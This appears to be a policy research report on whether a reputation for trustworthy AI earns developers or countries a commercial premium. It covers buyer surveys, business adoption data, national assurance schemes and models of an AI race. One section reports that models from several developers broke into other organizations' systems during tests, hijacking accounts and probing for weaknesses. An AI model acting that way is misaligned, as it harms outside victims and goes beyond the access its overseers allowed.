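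Trust may bring in customers without letting a developer charge each of them more. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents for various uses. The median ranged from $2 a month for mental health support to $8.99 for help at work. People who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, but among those willing to pay, people with more trust did not offer significantly more. Safety awards for cars had a similar effect, mostly increasing sales. However, the survey measured trust in AI generally, so it can't show what one developer would gain by being more trustworthy than another.

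None of these experiments measured what buyers would pay to protect strangers from a cyberattack or another severe harm.

### Whose AI people trust

*Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, found that a median of 53% of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. This trust partly reflects what people think of the country in general. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favorable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, but only 12% of those with an unfavorable view did. An unpopular foreign policy could therefore reduce trust in a country's AI, however safe its models are.

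A 2026 poll by the consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries which AI models they trusted. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that they trusted their own country's models most, followed by Japan's and then America's. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives net scores (trust minus distrust) of +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China. Yet clear majorities in 11 of the countries thought China was ahead of the United States in AI. Japan's AI developers are much less prominent than America's or China's, so its high score probably reflects its other products or general image more than experience with its AI.

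The preference for domestic AI limits how much a national reputation can help exports. Some Chinese users interviewed for Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* felt safer with Chinese tools because they believed their data would stay in China. In a survey experiment by Cheng (2026), messages about technological threats to the nation made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system. If buyers everywhere favor their own country's AI, a good reputation may do more to keep domestic customers than to win foreign ones.

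*Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products* (Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separated the effect of a country's rules from that of its companies. The researchers described an imaginary app that reads users' email to help them write, and varied where it stored their data. Willingness to use the app was 8 to 11 percentage points higher when the data was stored in the EU than in Hong Kong. After the researchers allowed for people's preference for their own jurisdiction, the EU kept its advantage over Hong Kong, but the United States had no clear advantage. An American developer could benefit from the EU's advantage by storing data there, so Europe's reputation for strict rules would help foreign companies as well as European ones.

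A model's origin may also matter less to people once they start using it. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants discussed a controversial topic with a new model after being told it was either American or Chinese. The model was equally persuasive with either label. In the Public First poll, most people who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that seven of the ten leading AI brands had lost trust among Americans over the previous year while reported use kept rising.

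### What businesses buy

Payment records are better evidence than surveys. Ramp, a US company that handles business expenses, counts how many of its customers pay each AI developer. Its sample covers more than 85,000 businesses, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that the sample consists largely of US companies and that the count doesn't measure how much they spend.

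Anthropic has presented itself as a safety-focused company since its founding in 2021, so its sales might show whether buyers pay a premium for safety. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* reports that business adoption of Anthropic was 14.3% in October 2025. By April 2026 it had risen to 34.4%, passing OpenAI's 32.3% for the first time, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

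The timing makes safety an unlikely main cause of Anthropic's growth among businesses. Anthropic already had its reputation for safety in mid-2023, when fewer than 1% of businesses paid for its products, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*. Something else must have changed, most likely how useful its products were. Many customers also weren't choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI. In early 2026, 16% of businesses paid for both, twice the share a year earlier. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian describes a company whose engineers prefer one model and whose sales team uses another.

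Safety could still have helped Anthropic once its products were good enough, for instance by reassuring a bank's lawyers. To find out, someone would have to ask customers why they switched, or compare models of similar ability and price. Fable 5 had unusually strict safeguards, and Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, called its adoption "mediocre" in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. But its price or the 18 days when it was unavailable may have put buyers off, so this is weak evidence that they disliked the safeguards.

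Businesses respond to price. Kharazian expects cheaper models to threaten the revenue growth of both OpenAI and Anthropic (*AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, 2026).

### Why American companies use Chinese models

Some of the cheapest capable models are Chinese, and American companies use them despite security warnings from the US government. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs said companies chose these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They also recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

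These companies may still be considering safety. A company that downloads a model's weights can run it on American servers, where the Chinese developer cannot read the company's data or cut off the service. Many buyers consider this enough. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Artificial Analysis, 71% of US respondents and 87% of EU respondents were willing to use Chinese models, but more than half would do so only if the model ran outside China (Jiang, *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*). Running a model outside China protects the buyer's data, but it doesn't stop the model from helping someone with a cyberattack. A buyer can therefore address the risks to itself and still use a model that is dangerous to others.

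In Tsoy's theory, companies that use a free model also tend to have less safety work behind their products, because no developer earns a fee for safety work that benefits all the companies. The savings may also be smaller than they look. Asia Times reported in August 2026 that Chinese models cost less per token, a small piece of text, but that many businesses pay more overall because the models need more tokens to finish a task.

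ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that political bias has not driven buyers away either. A company that uses a model to write code may never ask it about Chinese politics.

The Beijing developer Moonshot is a rare example of a company that gave up some capability to prevent severe harm. It removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking, though less so than it would have been without the change.

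Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on December 3, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so Moonshot evidently could make the change and stay competitive. There is no evidence that customers asked for the change or paid more for it. Moonshot also had political reasons to look responsible, because Washington had accused it of building its models with stolen American technology.

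### Governments as customers

Governments have been more willing than businesses to reject a model because of where it comes from. In early 2025, Australia and Taiwan barred government agencies from using DeepSeek, and several South Korean ministries blocked it on their computers. Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. These governments mainly worried about what DeepSeek might do with users' data, and few reported finding that its models gave more dangerous answers than others.

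South Korea also suspended new downloads of the app in February 2025, and they resumed in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. This is close to what supporters of a national reputation hope for, since a developer improved its conduct to regain access to foreign customers. But DeepSeek acted under pressure from a regulator, and the improvement concerned privacy rather than safety.

The US government has also punished a developer for its safety limits. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security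 risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

A military customer wants a supplier that will not refuse it in an emergency, so it can see a limit on use as a defect. Other customers could take the same dispute as proof that Anthropic keeps its promises. The share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose from 34.4% in April to 43.8% in August, so the dispute doesn't seem to have seriously harmed its commercial sales, though this doesn't mean it helped them. Governments abroad could draw the opposite lesson from the one Anthropic intended, because the case shows that an American developer can come under heavy pressure to drop its limits.

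### The break-ins of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several incidents in 2026 in which American developers' models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts there and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July 30 and September 9 and describes them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta confirmed a break-in by one of its models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini broke into three companies, according to The Indian Express (September 2026).

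If American developers share a reputation, these incidents should have damaged it, as Volkswagen's cheating damaged the reputation of other German carmakers. Nobody appears to have measured any effect on the developers' foreign sales or on governments' purchases.

The available evidence comes mostly from the United States. Anthropic's share of businesses in Ramp's data rose by about 3 percentage points a month between April and July, but by only 0.34 points in August, the first full month after the disclosures began. A loss of trust could explain the slowdown, but Kharazian points to cheaper models and the weak adoption of Fable 5, and AI adoption among businesses slowed overall that month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total business spending on AI still reached a new peak in October, 1.65% above September. Any damage to American developers as a group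 was therefore too small or too brief to stop spending from growing.

Security professionals quoted in *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* (Tredger, 2026) also thought that businesses remained enthusiastic about AI agents. Several work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. An Accenture executive said in *OpenAI Hugging Face Hack Shows Autonomous Threats Are ‘No Longer Theoretical’* (Alspach, 2026) that the incident was a turning point in how people discuss the risks of poorly governed AI. Worried businesses may therefore buy security software and advice while keeping the same AI model. Their extra spending on safety would then go to security firms instead of the safest developer.

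Buyers also had few other options. Customers who distrusted Volkswagen could buy a Toyota, but the break-ins involved most of the leading American developers, and many buyers trusted the main alternatives, Chinese models, even less. Because the victims were mostly outsiders and some of the models were unreleased, a business could be alarmed by the news and still see no risk in the product it was using.

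Researchers could look for an effect by comparing American developers' sales abroad with those of French or Chinese developers before and after July 21, when OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. They could start with website visits. Conversable Economist's *US-China Competition for AI Markets* (2026) describes how two RAND researchers tracked monthly visits to American and Chinese AI services from 135 countries around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025. However, visits do not capture models that organizations download and run themselves, which may be the ones a foreign government would choose if it no longer trusted American companies.

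## Countries that present their AI as trustworthy

Several governments already present their country's AI as trustworthy. Their strategies differ most in who does the checking.

| | What it promises | Who checks | Buyers it has in mind | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI that people can trust because the law sets limits | Mostly the makers | European businesses, public bodies and consumers | The main rules start in December 2027 |
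| Singapore | A "trusted hub" for AI companies | The companies, with free government tools | International companies working in Asia | Testing tools and a pilot program, but no clear effect on sales |
| United Kingdom | Expert testing of anyone's AI | A government institute and private firms | Governments, and businesses that use AI | A £1 billion industry of uncertain quality |
| United States | Secure American technology for allies | Auditors whom the developers hire | Foreign governments and companies | The deadline for hiring auditors is December 31, 2026 |
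| China | Safety standards for a system's whole life | The state | Mainly users in China | Strict checks at home, few on models that foreigners download |

### Europe's bet on demand

The European Union has made the boldest claim about sales. When the European Commission, its executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, it predicted that "higher demand due to higher trust" would help the European market flourish. In *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, the Commission still promises more use of AI, more investment and a leading global role for Europe. The economic reasoning is sound, since a law that keeps out the worst products can bring back wary buyers.

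A law that every seller must obey cannot help one seller win customers from another at home. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) estimate in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that complying would cost up to 17% of the investment in a high-risk system. A company that spent €1 million on an AI hiring system would pay up to €170,000 more. If it earned €500 from each customer, it would need up to 340 extra customers to recover the money. For the industry as a whole to recover its compliance costs, those customers would have to be businesses that would not otherwise have bought AI.

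The law calls a use high-risk if it can seriously affect someone's health, safety or rights. Examples are software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assists a surgeon. The maker must manage the risks, document how the system works and make sure that people can oversee it. It then declares that the system complies and adds a CE mark, the label that toys and machines already carry in Europe. (CE stands for *Conformité Européenne*, or European conformity.)

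In most cases the maker does the conformity assessment itself. Under the proposal Siegmann and Anderljung studied, an outside body had to check only systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, and AI in products that already needed an outside check. The final law largely kept this arrangement. A hospital can assume that an outside body has probably examined a diagnostic tool with the mark, but an employer using a hiring program with the mark must rely mainly on the maker's own assessment.

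An AI maker that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined 3% of its worldwide sales, which makes its claim to follow them somewhat more credible. But the Commission expected each country to need only 1 to 25 extra staff to enforce the law, so regulators could miss many violations.

General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude don't carry the mark, because it applies only to systems with a high-risk use. Developers of the most capable models have a separate duty to assess and reduce severe risks, and the Commission points them to a code of practice, but neither gives customers a label to look for.

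The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable last updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025, so that makers would know in detail what to do. The bodies missed that deadline and another in August 2025. In May 2026 the EU amended the law to delay the rules for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The first standard, on makers' quality management, came out in October 2026.

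This delay hurts companies that prepared early, because a maker that was ready in August 2026 has to compete for another 16 months with makers that have done nothing to prepare. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the law's requirements for high-risk systems were too strict from the start, but also criticizes the amendments, which mostly gave Brussels more time. Nobody can yet say whether the law raises demand, because no maker has had to meet the high-risk rules.

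### What became of a 2022 forecast

Writing a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Siegmann and Anderljung expected international companies to sell some EU-compliant systems everywhere, particularly medical devices and some worker-management software and legal technology. They thought credit scoring and government systems were less likely to follow European rules abroad, because companies already adapt these to each country. They also expected other governments to copy parts of the EU law.

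Some of their optimism came from the CE mark's record. Buyers in New Zealand treat the mark as a sign of quality because the country has no product safety mark of its own and its shops sell many Asian imports that consumers trust less. The mark has a similar effect in Australia. This gives European rules some commercial value in countries where they do not apply, though products made outside Europe can gain as much from the mark as European ones.

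Siegmann and Anderljung also described how the law might fail to spread. Companies might launch their products elsewhere first, or make separate versions for Europe. WhatsApp did something similar in 2021, when it introduced some of the most criticized changes to its privacy policy only for users outside Europe.

AI companies have since held products back from the EU. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones there until spring 2025, about five months after their American launch. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. These cases show that a company can respond to strict rules by serving the EU late or not at all, even though it is a rich market of some 450 million people. They don't show what effect the AI Act will have, because Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for large technology platforms and Meta's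 dispute was mainly about privacy law.

Evidence that the AI Act is changing how companies behave outside the EU is thin. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of what almost 3,000 companies disclose about their use of AI. Nearly half of those that cite the law have their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. But the law applies to any company that sells AI in Europe, so a foreign company would cite it even if it planned to comply only there. Finding the same safeguards in products these companies sell elsewhere, such as in Canada, would be better evidence.

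Other governments have borrowed from the EU's AI Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets extra duties for "high-impact" systems, a category similar to the EU's "high-risk" systems. The government postponed fines for at least a year, so it is too early to tell whether the law has made Korean AI safer or easier to sell.

If the European approach does spread, it may promote Europe's values less than its supporters hope. The EU has broad powers to regulate its common market but no general power to make laws on fundamental rights, so it wrote the AI Act largely as a product safety law. Product safety law suits dangers that engineers can measure, such as how often a surgical robot slips, but it is poorly suited to harms such as damage to democracy or many small unfair decisions that add up. A company that meets the European standard, or a government that copies it, may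 assume it has dealt with those harms too.

The EU made this more likely in negotiations on an AI treaty at the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organization with 46 member countries. The treaty could have covered what product safety rules leave out, but the EU pressed for one that fitted its own law. Its wish to set the global standard therefore made it harder to protect the values behind that standard. This objection is weaker for a country that would otherwise have no AI law, since even incomplete rules add some protection, and stronger for one that would have written broader rules.

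### Singapore's testing tools

Singapore hopes that being a "trusted hub" will attract companies to build, test and run AI there, whoever made the underlying model. It is too small to change foreign products by threatening to exclude them from its market.

In 2022, Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a framework and software toolkit that companies can use to test their own AI systems. The software measures a few things directly, such as whether a loan program makes more mistakes about women than about men, or how far its accuracy falls when the data contain errors. The company then answers questions about how it manages the system and supplies documents as evidence.

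AI Verify measures only three of its framework's 11 principles: fairness, robustness, and explainability (whether people can tell what led to a decision). For the other eight, which include safety and security, it relies on the company's answers and documents. The company gets a report that it can show to customers. There is no pass mark, and Singapore states that a tested system may still be unsafe, so each buyer has to decide whether the results are good enough.

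The original software could not test large language models. In 2024 Singapore released a separate toolkit for them, Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Beijing developer Moonshot AI). In 2025 Singapore paired 17 organizations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, which examined finished applications rather than the underlying models. Testing applications is sensible for a country whose companies mostly build on models developed by others.

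Singapore has also matched AI Verify to the US government's voluntary risk framework and to international standards, so that companies can reuse their answers abroad. Singapore hopes to be useful to larger countries, as its drug regulator already is. But a drug regulator can inspect a factory and refuse a product, while AI Verify depends on what a company chooses to test and disclose.

There is also no good evidence that a report from Singapore's AI Verify helps a company win customers. The country's taxes, courts and location already attract international companies, so even a boom in AI investment there would not prove that trust was the cause.

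### Britain's market for testers

The United Kingdom wants to sell services that help people trust AI. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 520 companies in AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems and reporting on them. These companies employ about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The government thinks their yearly contribution could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 30% a year.

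Assurance, like AI, is a credence good. A bank, for example, canneasily tell whether a firm has tested its loan software well. The UK government admits that the quality of assurance services is unclear. Certificates of competence exist, but no organization with official UK accreditation issues them. The roadmap also cites a finding by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

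Officials considered certifying individual testers, testing methods or whole firms. They chose to begin with individuals because they thought the market was too young for the other two. They left certificates for AI products out of the plan.

One concern about certifying testing methods is that it can take too long. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for computer security, takes six months to a year on average, and an AI developer may have replaced its model by then. Certifying testers avoids this problem because their skills stay useful for longer than any one test. But a buyer then knows only that a qualified person examined the system, and still has to find out what that person concluded.

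The UK is not close to certifying even the people who test AI. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that the government and BCS, the professional body for computing, set up a consortium in June 2026 to build trust in AI. techUK, the industry association that leads the consortium's advisory group, says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that AI assurance still has no agreed list of skills and no professional body to set standards.

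Britain's best-known AI tester is the government's AI Security Institute, which examines new models before developers release them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of weaknesses and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Several national institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software.

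However, the institute has no legal right to examine anyone's model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. The request was poorly suited to promoting American AI, because a foreign bank has more reason to believe a British report on an American model than an American report on it.

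Prime Minister Andy Burnham now wants to turn the institute's expertise into international rules. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) outlines a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree during its presidency in 2027. It has four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly.
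- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries, and it is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting.

The Compact would reduce one source of national advantage, because developers could not charge extra for meeting a standard that developers in every other G20 country also met. But it would also create more work for testers, which would give Britain an advantage because its testers already know the tools.

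Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the cooperation of the United States and China. Both have their own testers and may not want British ones near their most advanced models. Britain is also asking other countries for safeguards that it has not written into its own law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants an international agreement first. Until the government passes a law, Britain's testing institute will depend on developers' goodwill.

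The institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This admission suggests that the institute cares about more than selling certificates. But it also gives buyers reason to be wary of anyone, British or not, who offers to certify that future models will be safe.

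### American audits and Chinese approval

In July 2025 President Trump ordered a program to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, so that other countries would adopt American technology and standards. Each package must include measures to keep its models and systems secure. The program gives allies mainly security and political reasons to trust American technology. That trust also depends on continued supply, which looked less certain after the order that led to the Fable 5 shutdown.

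The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals more directly with safety. It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

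The companies will therefore hire auditors before they know the minimum standards. They will also hire these auditors themselves, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did. Even so, the Accord could do more for safety than any of the other schemes, because it covers most of the leading American developers and could reach their unreleased models. To help American exports, it would also have to publish information for foreign buyers, unlike the White House, which has not published its framework for vetting models.

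Since 2023, China has required developers to register chatbots with the government before the public can use them, which involves testing how the model answers a large set of questions. The list of dangers starts with threats to the state and to socialist values, followed by discrimination, privacy violations and other harms. Approval therefore means that a model is politically acceptable as well as safe in some ordinary respects, and a foreign buyer cannot easily separate the two.

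On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards could cover dangers that a pre-launch check would miss, such as the theft of a model during training or a change in its behavior after an update.

China's existing rules give foreign customers little protection. They cover services for the public in China, so a developer need not register a model it offers only abroad, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters. India did the opposite with cough syrup and began by testing exports. If China's new standards also covered downloadable models, its developers would have more evidence of safety to show foreign buyers. Nguyen warns that European buyers might still not accept Chinese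 state approval.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 covers

Companies almost anywhere can obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It is roughly the AI counterpart of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. A company has to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess how its systems could affect people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier reviews the documents, interviews staff and comes back every year.

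The certificate covers a company's management system, and the certifier does not have to test the company's products. The company can apply for a single department or group of products, and it decides how much risk to accept. Suppose two companies sell chatbots that answer medical questions. One refuses to launch if more than 1% of the answers are dangerous, while the other accepts 5%. Both could be certified, as long as they can justify their limits and keep to them.

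Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate, and in 2026 its models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. The break-ins do not mean that the certifier made a mistake, because a well-managed company can have accidents, and the standard calls for investigating them, as Anthropic did. But the certificate did not cover how the models would behave, so a buyer who took it as evidence of that misread it.

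An advantage of certifying management is that procedures change less often than models. The certificate also helps a buyer choose between two small suppliers with no track record, because it shows that the certified one has somebody in charge of AI risk and a way to handle complaints. But it does little for a national reputation, because a company in Lagos can earn the same certificate as one in London.

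### What a country without frontier developers can gain

Few countries have a frontier AI developer, and Britain's best-known AI company, Google DeepMind, is owned by an American company. A government without a domestically owned frontier developer can still try to benefit from a reputation for trustworthy AI by testing AI, hosting it, building applications or using its power as a customer.

Testing frontier models is too small a business to support a national industry. At Wilson's estimate of $235,000 for a high-quality set of tests, testing all 857 model releases behind Thorbecke's figures would have brought in about $200 million over almost six years. British assurance firms already add several times that amount to the economy in one year. Most of their potential customers are businesses that use AI and want someone to check it.

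A public institute can help private testers find this work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, certify the firms that meet them. The firms could also use the certificate to win private customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also expect British firms to benefit from a workforce that knows Inspect. That advantage may not last, since Inspect is free software and a firm in Seoul can train its staff on it too.

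A tester from a country without a leading AI developer is more credible because it has no domestic company to protect, but it has no power over the companies it wants to test. The EU has solved this problem better than Britain. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models on the European market, because developers want to sell there.

Hosting AI models can be profitable without any expertise in AI safety. Because many buyers care where a service stores their data, a data center in Finland can profit from the country's good reputation while running a model developed in Hangzhou, China. But hosting the model in Finland does not make it safer for other people.

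Applications give a country more influence over safety. A regulator that understands medicine can test whether the Korean company's X-ray software finds tumors without investigating everything else the underlying model can do. But a foreign developer may change the model after the test. The Korean company would need a contract that guarantees notice of any change, and a small customer cannot easily insist on one.

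A government can insist on testing more easily than a smaller buyer can, because it buys more. Suppose it spends $50 million a year on AI services and refuses to buy any model that has not passed a $235,000 test. The test would cost less than 0.5% of the budget, and hospitals and banks could use the results too. A large developer might still decide that $50 million was not worth the trouble. If ten such governments accepted one another's tests, the developer could compete for $500 million a year by passing just one. At least one of the ten governments would need testers whom the other nine trusted, but none would need a frontier developer in its country.

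## Whether a safety premium can outweigh a race

In a race, a safety premium has to cover both the margin that keeps a seller honest and what the developer loses by letting a faster rival get ahead. A developer offered $500 million a year in government sales for passing a safety test would still refuse if it expected the test to make it lose first place in a race worth many billions.

### How a race lowers safety

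*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model of a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its ability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

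Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Bitter rivals value each other's success at 0 as well, so losing the race is as bad for them as a disaster. Suppose two bitter rivals know nothing about either team's ability, and the maximum ability is 1. If one of them lowers its safety level by 0.01, two things happen:

1. Its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth its safety level, *s*, so it gains about 0.01 × *s*.
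2. It would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster. It therefore loses 0.005.

A team gains more than it loses by cutting safety as long as its safety level, *s*, is above 0.5, so both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* gives formulas for the chance of disaster in other cases. In the table, milder rivals are teams that value each other's success at 0.5.

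| What teams know about ability | Two bitter rivals | Two milder rivals | Five bitter rivals | Five milder rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Their own only | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

These races are more dangerous when there are more teams and more hostility between them. They are also more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because a team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

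The model has no customers, but suppose each team also earns a safety premium of 0.25 × *s* from ordinary sales, whether or not it wins. The loss from cutting safety by 0.01 rises from 0.005 to 0.0075, so the two bitter rivals stop at a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster halves to 25%. But if only the winner collects the premium, they stop at 0.5 as before. By making a safe win more valuable, the premium then gives them more reason to be cautious and equally more reason to hurry. A reputation for safety can therefore restrain a race if it brings in money from products that developers sell before anyone has won.

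### How large the premium must be

In a hypothetical race between two developers, being first is worth 100 to either of them. If both are careful or both are fast, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one is careful, it has a 40% chance and the fast one has a 60% chance.

Against a careful rival, a developer can expect 50 by being careful and 60 by being fast. Against a fast rival, it can expect 40 by being careful and 50 by being fast. Care costs it 10 either way, so care pays only if the premium is at least 10. In general, the premium must be at least:

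(chance of winning if fast − chance of winning if careful) × value of being first

If being first is worth 1,000, the premium must be at least 100, even though the safety work costs no more than before. The real prize may be very large. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has advertised a total addressable market, meaning its sales if it won every possible customer, of $30 trillion. If being first were worth even 1% of that, a ten-point difference in the chance of winning would be worth $30 billion.

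Some safeguards slow a developer less. If the prize is worth 100, a safeguard that lowers the developer's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point needs a premium of only 0.1 to offset the loss. A reputation premium can therefore justify a week of testing even in a race where it could never justify a six-month delay.

Being first may also be worth less than developers think. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites research finding that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneers' work and know more about what customers want. The paper also points out that an AI race may have no finish line. Companies would then compete to stay ahead, and a company would profit from a lead only while it lasted.

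Even a large enough premium may not make both developers careful, depending on who pays it. The table shows what each developer can expect when the premium is 15.

| Where the 15 comes from | Both careful | One careful, one fast | Both fast | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No premium | 50 each | Careful 40, fast 60 | 50 each | Both fast |
| Buyers who pay extra for the safer of the two | 50 each | Careful 55, fast 60 | 50 each | One careful, one fast |
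| Customers who leave the less safe developer | 50 each | Careful 55, fast 45 | 50 each | Both careful |
| New customers for each careful developer | 65 each | Careful 55, fast 60 | 50 each | Both careful |

If buyers pay extra for the safer developer, the premium disappears once both are careful. A developer does better by being fast when its rival is careful (a payoff of 60 rather than 50) and by being careful when its rival is fast (55 rather than 50). The result is one careful specialist and one fast developer, and the fast one still has a 60% chance of being first. This is close to Nguyen's forecast of a divided market.

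The fast developer has a reason to improve only if its own customers leave. Carmakers faced something like this pressure, because a family that bought a car with a better crash rating usually did not also buy a rival's. AI customers are less likely to leave a developer completely. Many businesses pay two developers at once, and American developers' sales held up after the break-ins of 2026.

If safety enlarges the whole market, both developers can stay careful, because neither loses its premium when the other improves. The European Commission was counting on such growth when it predicted that greater trust would increase demand. But people who come to trust AI in general may buy from any developer. If two developers split equally the new business that one of them creates by being careful, that developer's care has to bring in 20 instead of 10 to be worthwhile. With five developers, it has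 to bring in 50.

Rivals might also slow down without losing customers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. If one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work. A reputation for trustworthiness could make such a commitment more believable, because a company that broke it would risk losing that reputation. However, customers would have to notice the breach, and they cannot easily see how a developer divides its resources.

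In the same model, if enough companies are racing, each keeps going even when it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt a company just as much if it had dropped out, and staying in gives it a chance to win.

### How people behave in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a racing game online and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. Each player acted as a company and chose safe or unsafe development each round. Unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, but nobody knew when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which players split if they tied.

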